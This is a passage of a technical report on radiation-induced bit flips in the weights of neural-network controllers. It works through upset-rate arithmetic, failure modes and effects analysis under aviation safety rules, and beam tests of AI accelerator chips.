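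The November 2025 storm makes that expectation look weak. Radiation passed aviation safety thresholds high above northern Britain and nobody issued a warning, according to Physics World's *A rare solar storm just revealed a hidden danger for aviation* (2026). Storms can also build up too fast for a crew to respond. Dyer's 2018 paper cites a rise time of 48 seconds for the 1956 event. Current alerts also produce at least ten false alarms for every true one, according to the researchers in AlphaGalileo's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026). An applicant who uses the quiet rate is therefore assuming that somebody will keep the aircraft out of storms.

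### Two unprotected controllers

Four upsets an hour per gigabyte is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit per hour. A small controller with 5,000 32-bit weights stores them in 160,000 bits, and a large one with 7 billion 8-bit weights uses 56 billion bits. In this example, neither has error correction, and both fly at 40,000 feet near the pole.

| Conditions | Upsets per hour per gigabyte | Small controller, flips per hour | Large controller, flips per hour |
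|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 4 | 0.00008 | 28 |
| Peak of November 2025 storm | 60 | 0.0012 | 420 |
| Peak of 1956 storm | 4,176 | 0.08 | about 29,000 |
| Largest ancient storm | 75,000 | 1.5 | 525,000 |

In quiet conditions, the small controller has one flip every 12,500 hours on average, so most aircraft would go years without one. But a fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have about 240 flips a year. Failure-effect analysis is needed to determine how many of those may be dangerous.

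The large controller has a flip about every two minutes. This rate is probably too high, because the Surrey figure is for static RAM, and a 7-gigabyte network would normally sit in dynamic RAM, which in modern devices tends to upset much less often per bit. If the cross-section per bit were a hundred times smaller, the large controller would have 0.28 flips an hour, or about three in a ten-hour flight. An engineer calculating the rate for a real aircraft therefore first needs to know which memory holds the weights.

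### How flips accumulate between reloads

These rates count new flips, but the controller computes with all the flips since the computer last loaded its weights. If the rate is *r* per hour and the last reload was *T* hours ago, then

expected number of flips = *rT*

P(at least one flip) = 1 − e^(−*rT*)

At the quiet rate of 28 flipped bits an hour, the large controller has about 280 by the end of a ten-hour flight and averages 140 over the flight. The table shows the effect of reloading more often, assuming the stored copy is intact.

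| Time between reloads | Flips just before a reload | Average number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 280 | 140 |
| 1 hour | 28 | 14 |
| 1 minute | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Even with a reload every minute, there is a 37% chance that at least one weight is wrong before the next one. Reloading limits how many errors accumulate, but the controller still computes with damaged weights part of the time.

The small controller has a 0.08% chance of a bit flip in a ten-hour flight. The risk is higher if it runs for months without a restart, as it might on a high-altitude drone. After a year at the same rate, the expected number of flips is 0.7 and the chance of at least one is about 50%.

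The fraction of bits that are wrong, called the bit error rate, doesn't depend on the size of the network. After ten hours without a reload in quiet conditions, it is five in a billion. According to the Surrey poster, the 1956 peak lasted about 1.6 hours over the UK. That long at the polar rate would leave nearly 47,000 flips in the large controller, but the bit error rate would still be below one in a million.

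### A formula from 2019

Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, made an early attempt to apply this reasoning to a network's weights. They considered a network on the ground with *N* parameters of *W* bits each, running for a time *T*, and gave the probability of at least one flip as

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(*N* × *W* × *T*/*t*) ≈ *N* × *W* × (*T*/*t*) × p

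Here *p* is the probability that one bit flips during a short interval *t*. The calculation uses *p* = 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ for an interval of one nanosecond, a value from earlier work on static RAM exposed to neutrons at ground level.

The paper states that a network with more than 10 million parameters has a probability "as high as 10%" of at least one flip in a month. That doesn't follow from the quoted rate. Ten million parameters of 32 bits make 3.2 × 10⁸ bits, and 30 days is 2.59 × 10¹⁵ nanoseconds, so the expected number of flips is

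3.2 × 10⁸ × 2.59 × 10¹⁵ × 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 1.1

The probability of at least one upset is 1 − e^(−1.1), or about 67%. The approximate formula doesn't work here because it would give 110%. One million parameters would give 10%, so the authors may have lost a factor of ten. The error makes the risk look smaller than their own figures imply.

Their rate works out to about 0.04 upsets an hour per gigabyte, roughly a hundredth of the Surrey figure for quiet polar flight. Memory would therefore have about as many flips in a seven-hour polar flight as in a month on the ground. At the same rate, the large controller would have about six flips a day in a ground robot, again assuming static RAM and no error correction.

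### What the calculation leaves out

The largest uncertainty in quiet conditions is usually the cross-section. The Surrey poster uses an average static RAM and notes that other parts can be five times better or worse. Dyer's 2018 paper mentions tested devices about ten times worse, and adds that slow neutrons, which the 10 MeV threshold excludes, can raise the rate by a similar factor in some chips. The quiet rate for the large controller could then be from about 6 to 280 flips an hour, not counting the difference between static and dynamic RAM. Engineers can narrow this range by testing the part that will fly, but a manufacturer may later change its production process without changing the part number.

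The sum above covers only nuclear reactions, but in newer circuits with features below 65 nanometres, slow protons, muons and electrons can flip bits directly. The beam also has to match the flight environment, because particle energies differ between cosmic rays, solar storms and test beams, and a cross-section that increases with energy will have a different average in each.

The formulas for accumulation treat every flip as independent, but in the Saab experiment about 2% of upsets flipped more than one bit. This matters most for error-correcting memory that repairs one flip per 64-bit word, because assuming independence can greatly overestimate its protection. Suppose the large controller has such memory and nothing corrects the stored words during a ten-hour flight. If all flips were independent, the expected number of words with two flips would be about 0.00006. But 2% of 280 upsets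 is five or six multiple-bit events. Even if only one in a hundred of those put both flips in the same word, the expected number would be 0.06, about a thousand times higher.

Engineers calculate the rates of functional interrupts and latch-ups separately, using cross-sections per chip instead of per bit. Dyer's paper gives a rate of 0.01 latch-ups per hour at the 1956 peak for one 4-megabit memory prone to latch-up. A few such chips could be a bigger danger to the small controller than its 0.08 bit flips per hour, since most of those flips would have little effect.

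Engineers can also learn very little about consequences from the rate. They can divide it by bit position. About 3.5 of the large controller's 28 hourly flips hit the top bit of an 8-bit weight, and the small controller has a flip in one of its highest exponent bits about once in 400,000 hours. But how far a flip changes a command depends on which weight it hits and what the vehicle is doing at the time, and the sum includes neither.

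## Failure modes and effects analysis applied to a neural network

Engineers usually connect a fault rate to its consequences through failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways each part can fail and, for each failure, record what happens to the rest of the system, how the equipment or crew would detect it, and how severe the result is. This works when engineers know what each part is for, but nobody knows what an individual weight in a neural network is for.

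### How engineers analyse conventional equipment

The main guidelines in civil aviation are SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), the current version of a 1996 document. They are voluntary, but the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recognises the ARP4761 methods as a valid way to show that an airliner's systems are safe.

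Engineers first list the aircraft's functions, such as controlling pitch, and ask what would happen if each one stopped or worked wrongly. They then put each outcome, called a failure condition, into one of the FAA's five severity classes. The more severe the class, the less often the condition is allowed to occur.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None |
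| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a target for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that all systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. The limit is a convention because the 100 is an assumed round number.

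The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Engineers must assume that any one element will fail during a flight, however unlikely that failure is, and show that the aircraft survives.

A fault tree then works backwards from a failure condition to its possible causes, which FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) called the "how could it happen" approach. Suppose the elevator moves wrongly only if a computer sends a wrong command and a separate monitor fails to block it. The computer sends a wrong command once in 100,000 hours. The monitor fails without warning once in a million hours, and mechanics test it every 100 hours, so on average it is out of action for 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. The tree multiplies the two:

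10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is within the catastrophic limit, but it would be five times the limit if the monitor were tested only every 1,000 hours. Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA counts a set of failures as one failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

FMEA works upwards from the parts to supply the numbers at the bottom of the tree. In a row for a pitch-rate sensor, the failure mode might be a broken connector, which makes the reading drop to zero. The computer then stops damping the aircraft's pitching motion, and the ride in turbulence gets rougher. Within a tenth of a second, a second sensor's reading differs from the first, so the computer switches to the second sensor and the engineer enters the severity as minor. The row also has a failure rate, usually from service records of similar connectors.

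### How particle strikes enter the analysis

Upsets are a fairly recent addition to this process. According to ATSB's *Single event effect general risk to avionics*, no specific certification requirements covered them, and designers had long lacked formal guidance. The current European guidance is EASA's *Single Event Effects (SEE) Caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2018), which EASA still listed as a final version in December 2025. EUROCAE's *Development of Atmospheric Neutron Single Event Effects Analysis for Use in Safety* (2018) provides a worked process in 39 pages.

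Mutuel proposes a procedure for any equipment that can contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Engineers list the sensitive chips, note what protection each has, and calculate an upset rate for whatever the protection doesn't fully cover. If the upset rate is less than a tenth of the failure rate from the FMEA, they treat it as negligible. Otherwise, they add the two rates and check the sum against the fault tree's allowance. If the sum is too high, they redesign the equipment.

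The same study analyzes a cockpit display. Upsets in the main processor could cause the loss of a screen at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is negligible compared with 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for other failures. A programmable chip in the backlight has an upset rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is more than a tenth of the rate for other failures, but the total of 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour is still within the allowed 10⁻⁴.

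The study gives no calculated rate for the graphics processor, the type of chip closest to those that run large networks, because the rate depended too heavily on the chip's internal architecture. Instead, the engineers put the processor in a neutron beam and saw no effect on its behaviour. This result is reassuring for a display, which redraws its image many times a second and so overwrites most errors, but not for a network's stored weights.

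Many upsets have no functional effect, so engineers may derate the upset rate, which means dividing it by the average number of upsets per functional failure. Mutuel puts that number between 10 and 100 and recommends 10 when there are no data. For the small controller of the previous section, with 0.00008 flips an hour, a factor of 10 leaves 8 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour. If every failure were catastrophic, that would be 8,000 times the limit. Engineers can also count only the bits that a design uses, but this hardly helps with a network that reads every weight on every pass.

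The European space standard in SPENVIS's *Single event effects* notes that spacecraft engineers commonly analyse the worst case for the system, and warns that predicted rates can be wrong by a factor of 10.

### Corrupted variables in conventional software

For software, the rows of an FMEA can be variables instead of parts. An engineer takes a variable such as altitude error and considers what happens if it is too high, too low, stuck or meaningless. The engineer then finds each line of code that reads the variable and traces the wrong value to the elevator. The engineer can also use the variable's meaning to devise a check, since an aircraft's altitude can't change by 1,000 feet in a hundredth of a second. Mutuel lists range checks of this kind among the usual software defences, along with repeated calculations and frequent refreshing of critical data.

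What a variable represents can also determine its severity class. In the cockpit display, an upset in an input chip can put a wrong number on one screen. Mutuel classes this as minor for critical parameters, where a feedback monitor catches the error, and as major for other parameters, where nothing catches it.

Engineers can wrongly predict the effects of faults even in software they know well. Bombarda and Conti (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, simulated 13 realistic faults in an electric bicycle's motor control system, and five had effects the engineers hadn't expected. Fault effects are much harder to predict in a learned controller than in conventional software like this, so engineers have to rely even more on simulation.

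### Rows for a learned pitch controller

Suppose the small controller flies an airliner, and one of its outputs is the elevator command. An engineer starts a bottom-up FMEA with the weight that connects unit 12 of the first layer to unit 40 of the second. The failure mode is that the weight's highest exponent bit changes from 0 to 1, which gives unit 40 an enormous input whenever unit 12 is active. The engineer must then record which function the aircraft loses, but no document says what unit 40 contributes to pitch control. The engineer can find out only by running the network, and the answer may change with airspeed.

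The small controller would need 160,000 such rows. The large one has 56 billion bits, so at one second per row the analysis would take nearly 1,800 years.

A neural network's large number of parts does not in itself prevent failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers analyse a conventional processor without listing every transistor, by treating it as a few blocks and working out how each block can fail. Because they know what each block does, they can also estimate how often each kind of failure occurs. For a network, however, they need experiments to estimate how often bit flips cause each kind of wrong output.

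Several recent publications on FMEA and AI deal with other questions. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews the use of AI to help engineers carry out an FMEA. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists FMEA among the strategies for managing risk in systems built on language models, and defines it as a bottom-up evaluation of all component failures. If each weight counted as a component, an FMEA under that definition would again require the 56 billion rows.

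The top-down half of the analysis works better because the elevator command has a known meaning. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* considers functions that work only partly or at the wrong time, and assesses each failure in every phase of operation. For the pitch controller, six output failures cover most of what can go wrong. The severities below are illustrative judgements that assume an independent backup takes over as soon as a check detects the failure.

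| Elevator command | Effect on the aircraft | Detection | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Elevator briefly stays where it was | Timer, within a few cycles | Minor |
| Out of range | Elevator starts moving towards its stop | Range check, within one cycle | Minor |
| Late | Corrections arrive after the aircraft has moved on | Time stamp, within a few cycles | Minor |
| Oscillating | Repeated loads on the tail, possible injuries in the cabin | Count of reversals, after a second or more | Major |
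| Frozen | Pitch drifts and gusts go uncorrected | Comparison with changing inputs, after several seconds | Major in cruise, hazardous just above the runway |
| Wrong but plausible | Aircraft climbs or dives smoothly | None from the command alone | Catastrophic |

Any of the six failure modes would be catastrophic if it lasted and there were no backup, since an airliner that has lost pitch control can't land safely. If there is a backup, the severity depends mostly on how quickly a check detects the failure. The JetBlue upset, in which the backup took over within seconds, would be classed as major based on the injuries it caused.

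Weight faults mostly cause the failures that are harder to detect, because the command still arrives on time. Late or absent commands are more likely to come from a functional interrupt. A huge weight can drive the output out of range, which is easy to catch. But many controllers end with a function that limits the output, so the command may instead stay at full deflection, which is within the permitted range. A smaller change in a weight can produce a command that is wrong but plausible.

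The command may also be wrong only some of the time. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of a ship that can turn to port but not to starboard. A damaged network might likewise correct a nose-up gust but not a nose-down one. In calm air, the fault would be what the FAA calls a latent failure, a failure that is not detected or announced when it occurs.

For latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the FAA accepts a failure rate multiplied by exposure time of less than 1 in 1,000. The exposure time is the interval between one moment when the item is known to work and the next. On the pessimistic assumption that every flip is dangerous, the small controller reaches 0.0008 after ten hours, just within the limit. The large one, with 28 flips an hour, would need all its weights checked every 0.13 seconds, which means reading about 54 gigabytes a second.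 That rate is not implausible, since the chip has to read the weights on every pass anyway.

### Grouping faults by layer and bit position

A possible compromise is to write one row for each group of similar faults. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, examine flips by layer, type of parameter and bit position in networks that label each part of an image. The small controller has three sets of weights, three sets of biases and 32 bit positions, so grouping its faults in the same way gives 192 rows. An engineer could review that many in a few days.

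Each row of the analysis covers a group of bit flips but has only one effect and one severity. The row is accurate if all the flips in the group have much the same effect in every flight state. If their effects differ, the engineer has to find the worst flip and enter its severity, because an average over the group can hide a catastrophic flip among thousands of harmless ones.

There is good but limited evidence for grouping by bit position. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped bits in the 32-bit weights of three image classifiers. In one, ResNet-50, 99.8% of the errors caused by weight flips came from the highest exponent bit, where a flip makes an ordinary weight enormous. The next three exponent bits are almost always 1 in trained weights, so flipping one usually shrinks the weight.

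Roughly four in ten or more flips of the highest exponent bit in ResNet-50's weights must have left the classification correct. A weight fault caused a wrong classification in about 1.8% of cases, but at least one random flip in 32, or 3.1%, hits that bit.

The sign of the weight probably explains part of the difference. Reviewing earlier work, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues report that sudden jumps are more dangerous in positive parameters than in negative ones. Many networks use units that output zero when their input sum is negative, so a hugely negative weight may only make a unit output zero. If the units can output negative numbers, negative weights become dangerous too. Faults should therefore also be grouped by the weight's sign, the type of unit, and whether the bit was 0 or 1 before the flip.

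Results from image classifiers may be too optimistic for a pitch controller. A classifier is right as long as the correct label has the highest score, so many small errors don't affect its answer. Almost any change in a pitch controller's weights changes the elevator command by some amount, and the aircraft's response depends on how long the error lasts.

Geissler and colleagues also come closer than the other publications here to a safety analysis of weight faults. They calculate risk by fault type, not weight by weight:

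loss = probability of fault × [(1 − probability of detection) + (1 − probability of mitigation)]

risk = sum over fault types of loss × severity

The bracketed term in the formula can reach 2, which would make a loss more likely than the fault, but the formula is a reasonable approximation when detection and mitigation are both nearly certain. The analysis bases severity on the kind of mistake, because some confusions between types of road user are more dangerous than others. It treats the probability of a fault as a fixed property of the hardware. An aircraft engineer would have to enter the bit-flip rate and show that the result meets the limit.

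### How many trials the limit demands

The catastrophic limit and the flip rate together determine how many flips may be catastrophic. For an unprotected controller, the permitted share is

share = 10⁻⁹ / flips per hour

In quiet conditions, the small controller has 0.00008 bit flips an hour, so at most 1 in 80,000 may be catastrophic. The large one has 28 an hour, so at most 1 in 28 billion may be. In either network, that share is two bits. Each bit flips 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour at this altitude and latitude, so two catastrophic bits reach the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic flips an hour, whatever the network's size.

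Flips of a highest exponent bit in the small controller occur once every 400,000 hours. If all of them were catastrophic, the rate of catastrophic failures would be 2,500 times the limit.

An applicant could try to show by random sampling that the share of catastrophic flips is low enough. The rule of three that gave 3 billion hours for test flights also applies here. If a share *p* of flips is catastrophic, the probability that *n* random trials all end safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about *n* = 3/*p*. The applicant would need about 240,000 trials without a catastrophe for the small controller and about 84 billion for the large one. A single catastrophe would raise the small controller's total to about 380,000.

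Injecting flips saves a lot of simulation time for the small controller, because each trial replaces 12,500 hours of flight. For the large controller, each flip replaces only about two minutes of flight, but a trial has to continue until the next reload, which could be hours away. Injecting one flip at a time would therefore take longer than simulating 3 billion hours of ordinary flight. It would also be unrealistic, because the large controller accumulates about 280 flips by the end of a ten-hour flight.

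Even these totals are enough only if the whole catastrophic limit is allotted to bit flips. Other hardware failures can cause the same condition, so part of the limit has to cover them. If bit flips are allotted only a tenth of it, the small controller needs 2.4 million trials and the large one 840 billion.

Engineers can do better with the small controller by flipping each of its 160,000 bits in turn, which takes fewer trials than the 240,000 random ones. This finds rare dangerous bits that a sample would probably miss. If two bits are dangerous, for example, 10,000 random trials have only a 12% chance of hitting at least one of them. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a study of an image-segmentation network in which badly designed samples failed to reveal the sensitive parameters.

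But testing every bit in one flight state gives little information about the others. Repeating the test for 10,000 combinations of speed, altitude, loading and gusts would take 1.6 billion simulations. At a tenth of a second each, they would take about five years on one processor core or two days on a thousand, which is practical. Covering ten levels of each of the ten sensor inputs would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ simulations, and a dangerous state could still lie between two levels. Formal proof can sometimes cover a continuous range of states.

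The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems and lets applicants rely on a disciplined development process instead. That process is meant to prevent mistakes in requirements and design, but a particle strike is a random hardware failure. Mutuel points out that upsets therefore belong in the fault tree. Even if a network is carefully trained and reviewed, the applicant still needs to know what a flipped weight does.

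### Does memory protection relax the demand?

A sensible designer would protect the weights with error-correcting memory. The network would then encounter far fewer bit flips, but a larger share of those may be catastrophic.

The arithmetic largely supports this. Suppose, as in the previous section, that 2% of upsets flip several bits and that one in a hundred of those puts two flips in the same word. The large controller has about 0.006 uncorrected events an hour, and at most 1 in 6 million of them may be catastrophic. Showing this takes 18 million trials instead of 84 billion. The small controller has 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ events an hour, so up to 1 in 16 may be catastrophic, and about 50 trials are enough. Since the common codes detect double flips, the computer could also reload the weights or switch to a backup before using the corrupted weights.

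The relaxed figures hold only if the claims about the memory are correct. The one-in-a-hundred figure is an assumption, and engineers would have to measure it on the actual chip. Error correction in main memory doesn't cover the copies of the weights in on-chip buffers and registers, unless those have their own protection. If a thousandth of the large controller's flips occur in unprotected copies, the rate of these flips is 0.028 an hour, nearly five times the rate of uncorrected double flips. Most of these faults would be brief, but the share that can be allowed to be catastrophic falls to 1 in 28 million.

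A lower rate also does not satisfy the rule against single catastrophic failures. The FAA makes exceptions only if the failure is dangerous solely in extremely remote conditions, or if it is so physically implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen. Neutron upsets are well documented, and if one particle flips two bits in a word, that still counts as a single failure. An applicant would have to show that no such event can cause a catastrophe, or let an independent system overrule the network.

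## Beam tests of chips running neural networks

A beam test directly measures how often a controller's output goes wrong, a number that a failure analysis requires and an upset rate per bit doesn't provide. Researchers run a network on a real chip in a beam of neutrons, protons or heavier ions and count how often the output differs from that of a fault-free run. The particles strike every circuit in their path, including schedulers and control logic that fault-injection software can't reach.

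### How the experiment works

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues tested graphics processors at the ChipIR and Los Alamos neutron sources for *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). About 3.5 million neutrons a second crossed each square centimetre, compared with about 13 an hour at sea level. One minute in the beam is therefore equivalent to more than 1,800 years at sea level.

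The researchers save the network's correct outputs in advance. During the test, the chip processes the same inputs repeatedly, and a program compares each result with the saved one. If the network stops responding, a software watchdog kills and restarts it. If the whole computer stops responding, a remote-controlled switch turns its power off and on again.

In service, two particles would almost never disturb the same computation, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs of the network. This let them scale the results down to natural conditions. The cross-section in these tests is for the whole chip and is based on output errors instead of flipped bits.

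*Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) describes this cross-section as the area of circuit that produces an output error if a particle hits it. The cross-section leaves out upsets that never reach the output, so engineers don't have to derate it for them. But it applies only to the program and chip tested, so a new network needs a new test even on the same chip.

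### Harmless errors, wrong decisions and crashes

Researchers sort the errors by consequence because each kind needs a different defence. A watchdog can detect a crash or a hang and hand control to a backup, but it doesn't detect silent data corruption. Researchers call a silent error tolerable if it changes some numbers but not the network's decision, and critical if it changes the decision.

*EdgeCortix SAKURA-I Machine-Learning, PCIe Accelerator SEE Proton Test* (Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues, 2024) describes a NASA test that shows how the sorting works. A low-power accelerator chip ran YOLOv5, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects in a picture, on up to five photographs while in a beam of 200 MeV protons. The percentages in the report correspond to the following numbers of runs.

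| Outcome | Runs out of 126 |
|---|---|
| No error | 17 |
| Temporary error, objects still correct | 67 |
| Temporary error, wrong objects | 1 |
| Lasting error, objects still correct | 5 |
| Lasting error, wrong objects | 3 |
| Communication lost | 33 |

Most errors slightly changed the network's confidence in a label and disappeared at the next computation. Lasting errors were rarer but more dangerous. Three of the eight runs with lasting errors produced wrong objects, compared with one of 68 for temporary errors, in which the network labelled two birds as both "bird" and "hot dog". In the worst cases, the network drew boxes in random places with high confidence, so a check on the confidence score would not have caught the fault.

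Some errors persisted after the host computer resent the network's parameters to the chip, and only a full restart cleared them. Roffe and colleagues suggest that the parameters had degraded in memory, but reloading should have repaired damaged weights. It seems more likely that a particle had changed a control setting that the reload did not overwrite. If so, scrubbing the weights would not be enough to protect a controller on this chip.

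The temporary errors probably disappeared because the chip fetched fresh data before each computation from external memory, which was outside the beam. In flight, particles would hit the memory too, and errors there would last. The results can't be converted into an error rate, since the report counts runs instead of individual errors and gives no cross-section.

Programmable logic chips can suffer another kind of lasting error. Their memory stores the circuit layout as well as data, so a bit flip can change the arithmetic circuit until the layout is reloaded. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) reports a test of such a chip at ChipIR, using a ready-made neural-network processor from Xilinx.

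### Faults that corrupt many values at once

A graphics processor splits a computation into many small tasks, called threads, and runs them in groups of 32. Shared circuits called schedulers decide when each group runs. If a particle upsets a scheduler, all 32 threads in a group can produce wrong results, even if every weight in memory is correct.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues looked for this effect in matrix multiplication, which makes up 70% to 86% of the operations in the networks they tested. They sorted the wrong results by the pattern of errors in the output matrix. Most had more than one wrong number, sometimes a whole row or column. Rectangular blocks of wrong numbers, which are potentially the worst pattern for a neural network, came from faults in scheduling or thread coordination.

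Experiments that flip only weights miss these blocks. The chip uses each weight in many products, so a weight fault can corrupt a row or column of the layer's output, but a scheduler fault can corrupt a whole rectangle even when the weights are intact. Google's accelerators instead use a systolic array, a grid of connected multiplying and adding units through which data flow. Rech (2024) describes this design in slides on fault propagation. A faulty unit in the grid can affect every value that passes through it.

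The team then tried to reproduce the beam results in software. They injected four types of fault into YOLOv3, an earlier relative of NASA's test network: a single bit flip in the result of one instruction, a random value in place of that result, random values across a group of 32 threads, and zeros across such a group. The mixture of faults caused critical errors 3.5 times as often as single bit flips did when the network used 16-bit numbers, and 8.7 times as often with 32-bit numbers. The mixture's share of critical errors was close to the share in the beam tests.

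That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team injected faults only while the network processed images that had already led to critical errors in the beam. They also injected equal numbers of each fault type, though some types are presumably much more common than others in a real chip. Still, the beam produced patterns that single flips in instruction results never did, so an assurance argument based on single flips probably underestimates the danger.

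### Error correction and critical errors

Error-correcting memory helped, but a larger share of the remaining silent errors were critical. Turning it on in an older graphics processor, the Tesla K40, raised that share from 8% to 61% for the first version of YOLO and from 5% to 25% for another object detector, Faster R-CNN. The codes repair flipped bits in memory, so the errors that are left come mostly from unprotected logic and tend to affect many values.

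Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues conclude that error correction doesn't reduce the number of critical errors, but their figures are hard to reconcile with this. They report that it lowered the total rate of silent errors for the first YOLO by 21%, which would mean that critical errors became six times as common. That makes little sense for a protective code. Their conclusion fits much better if they meant that the rate fell *to* 21% of its earlier value, because critical errors would then be 1.6 times as common for YOLO and a third less common for Faster R-CNN.

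Error correction also raised the rate of crashes by up to 30%, because the processor stops the program when it finds a double bit flip it can't repair. This is an improvement for a controller with a good backup, since a crash is easier to detect than a wrong command.

### Google's processor for orbit

Google's Project Suncatcher is a plan for AI data centres in orbit. To find out whether Google's chips could work there, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues exposed the company's Trillium tensor processing unit (TPU) to a beam of 67 MeV protons while it ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer, the type of network behind large language models (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025).

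They measured exposure in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. One rad corresponds to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, so one silent error per 17 rad gives a cross-section of

1 / (17 × 7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ cm² per chip

Google expects a dose of about 150 rad a year behind 10 millimetres of aluminium in the planned orbit. The last column shows that dose divided by the dose per event.

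| Event | Dose per event | Cross-section per chip | Events per chip per year in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20 rad | 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | 8 to 10 |
| Memory error beyond repair | 44 rad | 3 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | 3.4 |
| System crash | 5,000 rad | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² | 0.03 |

The silent errors came mainly from the chip's logic and static RAM. The server that feeds data to the chip was much more likely to crash, with one crash per 450 rad for its processor and one per 400 rad for its memory. In orbit that would be about 0.7 crashes a year, more than 20 times the chip's rate, so testing only the chip would miss most of the crashes.

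Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the silent error rate as one failure in about 3 million computations, assuming one computation a second, and consider this probably acceptable. For a controller, the rate per hour is more useful. A network that ran 100 times a second would still have about nine errors a year, but that would be only one in about 360 million computations.

The figure also counts each event as one wrong computation. The transformer test stopped at the first significant error, so it could not show how many later computations the same fault would have spoiled. That number could be large if the flip was in a weight held in static RAM.

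The experimenters also could not count the bit flips that the main memory corrected, because the manufacturer's firmware reports these only above a fixed threshold. The test therefore gives no raw upset rate for the memory that holds most of a large network's weights. A proton beam also does not reproduce the direct effect of the heavy ions in orbit.

The cross-section also gives a rough error rate for aircraft. The Surrey figure for quiet flight near the pole implies about 10,000 particles an hour per square centimetre at 40,000 feet. If neutrons and protons are about equally likely to cause an error, the TPU would have roughly one silent error every 13,000 hours. That rate is far lower than the 28 flips an hour calculated earlier for a large controller in unprotected static RAM, presumably because the TPU's main memory has error correction. But it is still about 75,000 times the limit for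 catastrophic failures, so whether the TPU could meet that limit depends on how many silent errors are dangerous.

### Which errors change a classification

Beam tests of image classifiers have given fairly reassuring results. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on 266 hours of beam time at ChipIR with Google's Coral, a two-watt chip for small devices that computes with 8-bit integers and has no error protection in its buffers. The tests covered six vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare every patch with every other.

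Few errors changed the classification, and when one did, the correct label was still among the network's top five. A transformer with 16 attention heads, the units that compare patches, had 5.3 times as many silent errors as one with eight smaller heads. The larger network was also more accurate, at 97% compared with 93%, so choosing the more accurate network may also mean more errors from radiation.

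The Coral doesn't give access to the values between layers. To find out which layers were critical, the researchers ran parts of the network separately in the beam, saved the corrupted outputs, and later fed them into the complete network. In the first step, which turns the image into patches, about 15% of errors changed the classification in the smaller network and about 20% in the larger one. Errors in the later transformer layers were more common but rarely changed the classification.

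Coelho and colleagues propose running the first step twice, which would add little computation because that step is a small part of the total. Their results also support grouping faults by layer in a failure analysis, at least for this kind of network.

### Walking controllers in a neutron beam

The results for controllers are much worse. In *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators* (2024), Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues tested four learned controllers on a Coral at ChipIR for 62 hours. Each controller makes a simulated robot walk or hop forwards. Hopper has one leg, Walker2D has two, Half Cheetah has one front and one hind leg, and Humanoid has a whole body.

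In half of the experiments, a small computer two metres from the beam simulated the robot. The Coral calculated the joint commands, and the simulator moved the robot and sent back the new position and speed. A wrong command therefore changed the controller's next input, as it would in a real robot. In the other half, the Coral processed prerecorded inputs, which gave more errors per hour of beam time.

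The highest rate was 176 errors per billion hours at ground level, for Half Cheetah with prerecorded inputs. Of these, 114 were silent errors and 62 were crashes. Bodmann and colleagues compare the total with the limit of 10 per billion hours for safety-critical devices in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. Using the total is strict, since a watchdog could catch the crashes, but the silent errors alone are about 11 times the limit.

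When a silent error occurred during a simulated walk, Humanoid stopped early in 83% of cases and Walker2D in 82%, which the researchers take to mean that the robot fell. Half Cheetah always completed its run, but usually with the wrong final speed or position. Its build is more stable, and the simulation doesn't allow it to fall sideways.

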